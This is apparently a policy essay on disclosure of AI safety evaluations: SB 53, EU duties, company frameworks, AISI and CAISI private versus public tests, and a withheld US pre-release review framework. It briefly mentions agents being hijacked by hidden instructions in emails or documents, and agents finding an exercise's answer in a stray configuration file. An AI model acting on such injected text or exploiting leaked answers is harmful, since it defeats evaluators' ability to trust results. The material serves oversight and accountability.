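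These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The delays the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and didn't postpone these duties.

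### Federal law and the state rules

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, but so far no federal law does. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

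Members of Congress have drafted bills that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that they later turned one part of it into a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models. After the November elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard was possible.

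Another exception in SB 53 matters more for pre-agreed plans: the law doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If Tarn's institute were federal and their contract forbade Tarn to mention the test, Tarn could argue that it needn't report the institute's involvement or findings. A confidentiality agreement for a voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 might have the same effect. New York's law has no such exception.

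### What became of the Seoul promise

Before these laws, companies made their main public promise in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed to be transparent about how they carried out the frameworks, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk" or reveal commercial secrets whose sensitivity outweighed the benefit to society. They would share the more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

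The promise had some effect. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, and by 2025 METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks. But each company decided for itself what to withhold, and the promise set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its promise. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

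California's lawmakers turned part of the promise into law with SB 53. They noted in the bill that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail. The law requires the transparency report to be published no later than the model's release, which would settle a dispute like the one over Gemini. The Seoul idea of showing trusted bodies what the public can't see remains mainly in the EU code.

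### How specific the companies' frameworks are

The companies' own frameworks could go further than the law by naming the tests and results that matter. The table compares whether three of them do. Companies revise these documents often, so the dates are important.

| Framework | Which tests it promises | Which results trigger action | A change after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, February 2026 | Regular reports on risk, but no fixed list of tests | Abilities described in words, such as speeding up AI research enough to fit two years of past progress into one | In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Its list of changes gave the reason: frequent rounds left too little time for thorough ones. |
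| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Automated tests in three risk areas, with deeper studies where needed. It does not fix the individual tests. | "High" and "Critical" capability, described in words. The automated tests have warning scores, but the framework does not give them. | This version narrowed a promise to test models specially trained for misuse. Steven Adler, a former employee, pointed out that OpenAI's list of changes left this out. |
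| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3, September 2025 | "Early warning" tests, without a fixed list | "Critical capability levels", described in words. The framework does not give the scores that raise an alert. | In February 2025, the company dropped its aim of testing after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. Its announcement highlighted other changes. |

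All three describe dangerous abilities in advance, so an outsider can at least ask whether a finished model has them. But an outsider couldn't learn from any of the three which test a model will face next or which score would delay its release. The company decides later, and mostly in private, what evidence would show that a model has a dangerous ability. Exact scores, if published at all, usually appear in the report that accompanies a new model.

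All three changes in the table loosened a promise about when or how to test. There may have been good reasons for each, and Anthropic gave a plausible one for its change. But readers could notice the other two only by comparing the old and new documents line by line. SB 53 should make such changes easier to notice, because a company must now justify any material change to its framework. However, the company judges, at least at first, which changes are material.

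A published trigger can lead to a dispute even when it is only a description. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not applying the protections against misalignment that its framework required at that level. OpenAI denied this, called the framework's wording ambiguous, and said it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The group could make its accusation only because the framework tied a result to an action, but the imprecise wording made the dispute hard to settle.

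### How much of Heron's plan would become public

If Tarn published only what it had to, Californians would learn before the test how Tarn sets thresholds in general and when it uses outside testers. They wouldn't learn that Heron will get ten attempts at each of 40 exercises and need stronger safeguards if it solves 10 of them. After the test, they could learn from a summary that Heron passed, if Tarn had to report on the hacking scenario at all.

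The AI Office would learn much more. It would know Tarn's risk tiers in advance, and around release it would see the methods, results and some samples. It could then judge whether the test was any good. But it wouldn't automatically receive the plan that Tarn signed in March, so it might not notice if the threshold had moved from 10 to 14 in October. To rule out such a change, it would have to ask for the original plan and some proof of its date.

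The laws therefore require a general policy before the test and a summary or report after it. They do not cover the test plan itself, which comes between the two and contains the specific promises.

### Publishing more than the law requires

SB 53 encourages companies to disclose more than the minimum, but it also gives them a reason not to, because precise commitments are easier to enforce than vague ones. A company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If Tarn writes the threshold of 10 into its framework and then releases Heron with a score of 12 and no stronger safeguards, it has broken the law. If the framework promises only "appropriate safeguards", the Attorney General would find a violation much harder to prove.

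The fine would be small, at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to owe it. A public finding that Tarn had broken its safety promises would probably hurt more. In the EU, fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary statement of what it considers good practice. Keeping two documents lets a company promise more in the voluntary one without risking a penalty for every missed target. It also makes the more ambitious promises harder to enforce, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still covers them.

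The duty to explain redactions also applies only to documents that a company publishes to comply with the law. If Tarn published Heron's plan voluntarily, it could leave out the scoring rules without saying so. Readers should therefore check whether a voluntary plan lists its omissions.

Publishing more can also hurt Tarn commercially. Rivals can copy its methods without paying for them, and journalists may report a crossed threshold that a less open company would never have mentioned. But Tarn also gets criticism early and can prove that it kept its word. If New York later requires companies to publish their plans, Tarn will have little to change, and regulators may use its format as a model. These benefits are plausible, but there is little evidence of their size, and the companies have loosened their frameworks, which suggests that they don't find the benefits overwhelming.

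Tarn could reduce the legal risk by promising in its framework to publish a plan before testing each new model, list what it has withheld, and publish any later change with the reason. The threshold of 10 would appear only in Heron's plan, so Tarn could correct a faulty threshold without breaking the law. The Attorney General could still penalise Tarn for changing the threshold in secret.

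## How government institutes combine published methods with private tests

Tarn controls only its own disclosures. The government institute that tests Heron also has to decide what to publish. Two real institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI in the United States, have enough of a record to learn from. Both publish much of their method and keep many of their tests private. This protects the tests, but readers sometimes have to take an important result on trust.

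### What AISI publishes and withholds

*AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) listed the kinds of test AISI would use and the risks it would test for. AISI kept the details of its methodology confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the results. It planned to publish only some results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

Three months later, AISI (2024) reported how five publicly available models had answered more than 600 private questions about chemistry and biology. The report also described the test itself. The questions covered four areas, from textbook biology to the use of laboratory robots, and some included misconceptions that a novice might have. Human experts could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. An AI graded the models' answers. It almost never accepted an answer that human graders had marked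 wrong, but it agreed with them much less about which answers were partly right. Most of the models did about as well as the experts.

Such details help readers judge the headline result. For example, only two experts answered each basic biology question and three answered each advanced chemistry question, so the human comparison depended on very few people. But readers couldn't check the questions themselves. They also didn't know which models AISI had tested, because it called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders didn't know whether these were the latest versions.

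The models' false names mattered most in the tests of safeguards. When AISI used its own attacks, the models complied with almost every harmful request at least once in five attempts. AISI gave each developer detailed findings about its own model, but the public couldn't find out which products were easy to misuse.

AISI also used private tests to check public ones. It gave the models 95 public hacking exercises and 10 private ones, and took the similar scores as a sign that leaked solutions hadn't raised the public scores. Ten exercises are too few to show this. If a model solves about half of each set, luck could plausibly explain a gap of up to roughly 33 percentage points between its scores on the 83 easier public exercises and the 10 private ones.

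The clearest example of separating method from test items is *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, a post by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen that would let another institute copy AISI's whole method without learning any of its questions. The post explains how AISI writes its questions, which includes checking whether a simple web search would give the answer and running two or three rounds of trials on people or AI systems. For each new AI system, experts usually grade 50 answers to check that the automatic grader still works. The post includes the grader's instructions word for word, except for two worked examples, which AISI redacted.

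AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems but doesn't name them, because AISI wanted to show trends rather than compare developers. It describes private question sets in biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 questions, on which human experts scored 38% and 48% respectively. AISI said it withheld details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, whereas the reason it gave for secrecy in 2024 was to prevent manipulation.

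In its factsheet for that report, *AI Security Institute* (2025), the UK government promised the public "visible proof" of the country's commitment to responsible AI. A trend line without names can show that models are improving, but not whether a particular company fixed a weakness that AISI found.

### AISI's current practice

AISI now publishes many results for named models, though it never kept all its results anonymous. Its list of posts includes late 2024 evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it carried out with its US counterpart before the companies released the models. In spring 2026 it published cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

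AISI's July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows how much an institute can disclose without releasing a task. It compares named models on 70 hacking tasks, which AISI chose from a set of 96 so that it could compare new results with old ones. Eighteen tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight suit experts with at least ten years' experience. Models got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. When AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and a larger budget, each open model still matched the same closed models.

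The post also covers The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers that a model has to break into in 32 steps. AISI published the average step each model reached and listed the features of real networks that this one lacks, such as defenders who respond to an attack. A security specialist can tell from this description that a model might finish the exercise and still fail against a well-defended company.

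AISI also gives away much of its software. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced that anyone could use Inspect, AISI's platform for running and grading tests. CAISI uses the agent built into Inspect, so outsiders can repeat CAISI's public tests with the same agent. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how agents behave on the institute's private tasks.

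Little of this amounts to a published evaluation plan. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) preregistration includes the headline statements it expects to make, but it mainly serves the institute's own staff. In 2024 AISI hoped eventually to define in advance which results would cross a threshold. Its July post shows that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs like closed models released four to seven months earlier, but it sets no score above which AISI would have considered the model too dangerous. AISI is not a regulator and leaves release decisions to developers, so it needs thresholds less than the institute that tests Heron does.

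### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

An American evaluation shows how much can depend on private tests. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and published the results on 1 May. CAISI found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best US models. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

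CAISI used nine tests in five domains. The table shows the scores of DeepSeek's model and three US models.

| Domain | Test | Public or private | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 32% | 46% | 32% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | Public | 74% | 79% | 73% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | Private | 44% | 60% | 41% | 78% |
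| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 72% | 74% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | Public | 90% | 91% | 87% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private tasks | Private | 46% | 63% | No score | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | Public | 97% | 92% | 90% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Public | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Public | 96% | 94% | 92% | 99% |

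CAISI built PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language and hidden test cases check the new version. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are the ones that ARC Prize sends to commercial models but does not publish. CAISI also built CTF-Archive-Diamond, using 285 hacking exercises from a university's training platform, but its later *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) labels that test public. DeepSeek's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond is an estimate based on some of the exercises.

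To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, here from 35 models and 16 tests, including older ones. Each domain counts equally, as does each test within a domain. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, the chances would be about 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

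CAISI gave DeepSeek's score a margin of error of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the best US models gained some 460 points in eight months, so 28 points is only about half a month of progress. But the margin doesn't account for the choice of tests, which could matter far more. A single score also doesn't show how results vary between tests. DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but trailed it by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2.

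### Why the two estimates differ

The explanation most damaging to DeepSeek is that its model had trained on public tests or close copies of them. This fits the software results fairly well, since the model was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified but 16 points behind on PortBench.

The result for GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, weakens that explanation. Its score fell 32 points between SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, slightly more than DeepSeek V4 Pro's 30-point fall. Opus 4.6 fell 19 points and GPT-5.5 fell 3. Either OpenAI had also tuned its smaller model to public tests, or PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones. All four models scored between 73% and 81% on SWE-bench Verified, so it can't separate them well.

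CTF-Archive-Diamond is another exception to the pattern of large gaps on private tests and small gaps on public ones. DeepSeek's model was 14 points behind Opus 4.6 there, almost as far as on the private tests, even though the exercises were public. Developers might have prepared less for it than for a famous test such as SWE-bench Verified, so the result doesn't rule out that DeepSeek prepared for the better-known public tests.

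The tests also differ in subject. PortBench requires a long stretch of independent programming and ARC-AGI-2 requires abstract reasoning, while most of the public tests cover science and mathematics. DeepSeek's model could be weaker at the first two even if it hadn't seen any of the tests in advance. AISI's trends report has the same ambiguity. Open models were about four months behind on an index of mainstream tests and up to eight months behind on METR's tests of long tasks. AISI suggested that developers behind the frontier might tune their models more heavily for mainstream tests, or that open models might struggle more with long tasks.

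The result depends heavily on which tests are included and how they are weighted. Averaging by domain, as CAISI does, gives Opus 4.6 a lead of 7.7 percentage points over DeepSeek's model. Counting all nine tests equally gives 4.8 points. With domain averaging, leaving out the two private tests reduces the lead to 4.0 points, and also leaving out CTF-Archive-Diamond reduces it to 0.6. The private tests therefore account for roughly half of the domain-averaged lead, and three tests account for nearly all of it. These simple averages are not CAISI's calculation and don't translate into months.

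DeepSeek also chose its own tests, and it had more reason than CAISI to pick ones that made its model look good. The two-month estimate therefore deserves no more trust than the eight-month one.

AISI's results offer a partial check on CAISI's, since the two institutes use different hacking tasks. On the narrow tasks, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. On The Last Ones, the model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. So a second government also found a lag of more than two months, at least in hacking. However, the two institutes work together closely, and outsiders can't inspect AISI's tasks either.

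### The objection that nobody can check the private tests

ollin, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, saw two ways to read the scores. DeepSeek might have tuned its model to public tests, or the US government might have found that US models do best on tests that only the US government can run. The comment wrongly counted CTF-Archive-Diamond as private, but the objection still applies to PortBench. An evaluator who notices faults that hurt some models and overlooks those that hurt others can tilt the result without meaning to.

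The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. It contrasted CAISI's chart, in which the gap between US and Chinese models widens, with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, in which the gap stays about the same. But an index that relies on mainstream public tests could miss the kind of tuning that CAISI suspects, which weakens the comparison.

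The suspicion of political motives has some basis. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". But in the 2026 evaluation, CAISI also found that DeepSeek's model cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests it compared.

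CAISI's report answers part of the objection. It states that CAISI had "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" and hadn't selected tests on the basis of results. CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, to rule out a faulty set-up. It also promised a fuller description of PortBench. These steps make a crude error or deliberate selection less likely. But CAISI gave no date for the commitment and no earlier copy of the list. A hash of the list published in March would have shown that it was fixed by then. Reproducing the GPQA-Diamond score also provides little evidence that PortBench treats every model fairly.

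Private tests can contain faults that only a close reading reveals. CAISI once discovered that agents had found the answer to a hacking exercise in a configuration file, where someone had accidentally left it. Published records can expose such problems. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how staff learned, from transcripts other evaluators had posted, that CAISI had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while the others had not. Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench in this way.

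In its July tests, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own cloud servers but reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through outside cloud services, so PortBench tasks left its control only when it tested US models. Nothing suggests that anyone kept the tasks or trained on them, but such a leak would make the US lead look larger than it is.

### Disclosures that could settle it

CAISI recommends that evaluators share their transcripts, or only those from a representative part of the test if they need to protect a held-out set. If evaluators cannot share even those, it recommends that they describe their settings and how they checked the transcripts for cheating. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI published the settings and budgets but no transcripts, and it did not describe how it had checked them.

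Different disclosures would test different explanations.

| Possible explanation | What CAISI could publish | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's model trained on public tests | Scores on new private tasks in the same format as SWE-bench Verified and of equal difficulty | DeepSeek's score falls much more than the scores of US models with similar ability |
| DeepSeek's model is weaker at the subjects of the private tests | Scores on program-rewriting tasks that were public before DeepSeek trained the model | DeepSeek lags about as far on these as on PortBench |
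| The choice of tests produced the gap | A dated list of the tests, the results of any that CAISI dropped, and the overall estimate under other weightings | The lag shrinks towards two months under other reasonable choices |
| PortBench contains faults that favour some models | A sample of tasks with transcripts, and an outside reviewer's report on the rest | Correcting the faults raises DeepSeek's score more than those of the US models |

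The first comparison would be the most useful, because it holds the subject constant and changes only whether the developer could have seen the tasks. CAISI should also run GPT-5.4 mini on the new tasks. If both models' scores fell by the same amount, there would be no more reason to suspect DeepSeek than OpenAI.

Releasing a sample of PortBench would do less harm than releasing part of an ordinary held-out set. Anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro, and publishing tasks later wouldn't change the existing copies. Outsiders could check CAISI's scores by running the released tasks on the same version that CAISI tested. CAISI would have to write replacement tasks to test future models.

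### The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI disclosed more about its method in two later assessments. Both appeared in July 2026, a month after an order to stop CAISI's reports.

For GLM-5.2, CAISI labelled most of its tests as public or private and gave the margin of error for each score. It also published the exact Z.ai prompt it used for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt, and a reader who didn't know about it could easily have mistaken the gap for a difference in ability.

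CAISI also published its formula for computing budgets. The formula counts output tokens in full, each new piece of input at 23%, and the total input, including text that the model reads again, at 2%. AISI reported the same month that raising such budgets changes both how capable models seem and how fast the frontier appears to move.

CAISI's descriptions of the private tests became vaguer as the subject became more dangerous. For hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take over an agent, it described what the simulated workspace contained and how attacks entered it. For cyber safeguards, it disclosed that there were 30 malicious requests and what kinds of activity they covered. For biology, it disclosed only that it had selected sensitive questions and measured whether models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right.

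Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but results on both a private and a public test cast doubt on that claim. On the private test, PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% against 61% for Opus 4.8. On the public SWE-bench Verified, it scored 75% against 87% for Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.6 had already scored 79% in April. Because the public results support the same conclusion, readers don't have to rely on PortBench alone.

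CAISI had changed its tests since April, however, so the overall scores in the two reports are not directly comparable. It added ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and dropped ARC-AGI-2, where DeepSeek's model had been furthest behind Opus 4.6. The report gives no reason for the change. An institute that fixes its tests before one evaluation can still change them before the next.

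UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using a public test, ExploitBench, and a private one, The Last Ones (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On both tests, it performed clearly worse than the leading US models and better than GLM-5.2.

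The institutes were open about how little they had tested. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, so they gave it a wider margin of error than other models' scores. They said they ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted, but did not elaborate. Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights, so the institutes may have been reluctant to send more of their private tasks through computers they didn't control.

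GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment but 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce, and the institutes published no explanation. Because ExploitBench is public, other researchers can run it on GLM-5.2 themselves and look for the cause. If the same discrepancy appeared in PortBench results, they would have to ask CAISI about it because they can't run that test themselves.

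### Other institutes

Other members of the international network have published less. Their public record includes Singapore's enclave pilot and the Canadian guide. The EU AI Office doesn't seem to have published how it protects the test material it receives. If it asked for some of Heron's final exercises, the institute would have to negotiate their protection before sending them.

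## The US review framework withheld from the public in 2026

In August 2026 the White House withheld from the public an entire framework for reviewing AI models before their release, going much further than AISI or CAISI had. A lawsuit has since made the government state its legal grounds for doing so, which outsiders can compare with what they know of the framework.

### What the order classified

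President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gives agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. The first is to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials may share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

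The second task is to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" that would get the model early. The order doesn't describe the framework as classified or require anyone to publish it. Under the order, the section can't be read to authorize a mandatory licence.

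Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. Partners may get the model well before the public does, so outsiders can't work out from its public release date when a review took place.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only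 that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

CAISI had already become less open in May, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That month the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about agreements for CAISI to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the halt. Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help companies avoid unsafe products. He also supported the National Security Agency's work on cyber risks and wanted the agency to work with CAISI, so he was not asking for everything to be public.

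The halt was partial. CAISI still published its July assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which used American models only for comparison. It isn't clear whether officials had lifted the instruction by then or it never applied to Chinese models.

Even those reports may have omitted findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary because CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such findings. He noted that the administration had told CAISI, in its own AI Action Plan, to publish them "as appropriate" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons wouldn't explain this omission, because knowing which subjects a chatbot avoids doesn't help anyone carry out an attack.

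### A finished framework that few people have seen

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not say what it contained or who had seen it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, White House staff went through the framework with a group of companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among them.

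Only companies taking part in the process will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). That leaves out companies the White House didn't invite, as well as researchers, policymakers and allied governments.

People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions.
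- The framework leaves out open models and doesn't restrict them after release.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, rather than a single office.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. That makes sense for a test, since an early version may lack abilities or safeguards that the final one has.

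The vague definition may be less of a flaw than it seems, because under the order the classified threshold sets the exact cut-off. Almost everything the public knows about the contents comes from these unnamed sources. The court papers in the later lawsuit repeat Axios's account, so they don't confirm it.

The framework is voluntary, but developers might not feel free to decline a review after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic. On 12 June the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend two models worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). The department relied on export-control powers and lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

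### The request and the lawsuit

On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy tried to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records but has nine exemptions. It wrote to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, participating companies and legal authority, and for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate the repair of software flaws.

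The cyber director's office replied that it had limited resources and would need more than 20 days. Protect Democracy sued all four bodies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government has created a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and that new models are already passing through it. It also alleges that the rules could be out of date within weeks, so a slow answer would be nearly as bad as none. The group asked for what it called the "procedural and contractual architecture", not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

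The science office's first release ran to 132 pages, which the AI researcher Gary Marcus published on 15 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows that officials had greyed out nearly everything. Readers could learn that Michael Kratsios, the head of the office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had been part of the conversation.

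The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record. On 2 November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had nevertheless declined to produce key documents. The refusal came in a letter of 30 October with an index of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what the index lists:

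| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government withheld all 60 pages and claimed that it couldn't reasonably separate any part for release. The request covered the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, but the index lists nothing described as such terms.

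Officials were approving partners for a covered model by 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework, so they were making these decisions before they had finished the rules for them. They were still sending such messages in mid-September, so the system was in use, but the index doesn't show how many models or companies it covered.

As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

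### The government's reasons

In August the White House official told Axios that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This states a preference for secrecy but no reason. The October letter relies on four exemptions.

Exemption 1 protects national security and, by law, covers only properly classified records. The letter claims that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". Using this exemption is hard to reconcile with the August remark, which Protect Democracy takes as an admission that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been speaking generally, or someone may have classified the document afterwards. If it was already classified when staff went through it with companies, everyone in the room should have had a security clearance.

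Exemption 3 covers records that another law keeps secret. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects certain information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. It isn't obvious how seven pages of review rules would qualify, unless they include material the companies supplied.

The government claims Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information, only for the messages about trusted partners. It says the partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. This is its easiest reason to understand, since a developer may not want competitors to know who its customers are.

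Exemption 5 covers presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberation. The protection for deliberation is meant for advice officials give before a decision, so it suits the draft order better than a finished framework. The protection for presidential communications can extend to final documents, so it may give the government a stronger case for withholding the framework.

The usual reason for secrecy in AI evaluation is that publication would help developers train towards a test. That reason is not among these grounds, and Cairncross didn't offer it when he spoke about AI oversight on 1 October. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that he warned that once the government gets directly involved, it tends to want to "adjust the dials directly", which would slow innovation. This is an argument for light rules, which can still be made public.

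The government could make a better case for withholding the framework than it has. Companies might hand over unreleased models more readily if the terms stayed private, and publication might help foreign spies learn where those models are. Both concerns apply to some parts of the framework much more than to others.

### What the critics want published

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories range from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accept that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but they want the "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details" released.

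They argue that if only the largest companies know the rules, those companies can plan around them and perhaps shape them, while smaller competitors have to guess. There is some support for this. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that the White House generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations, although a few smaller ones attended the August meeting. They also argue that Congress, which is considering its own AI laws, should see how the executive branch already reviews models.

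The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that an official review is meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims, which a secret review can't do. People may suspect favouritism if the government approves a model, or a grudge if it blocks one. Cato agrees that officials should hide details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but it wants "specific, targeted restrictions". It sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one.

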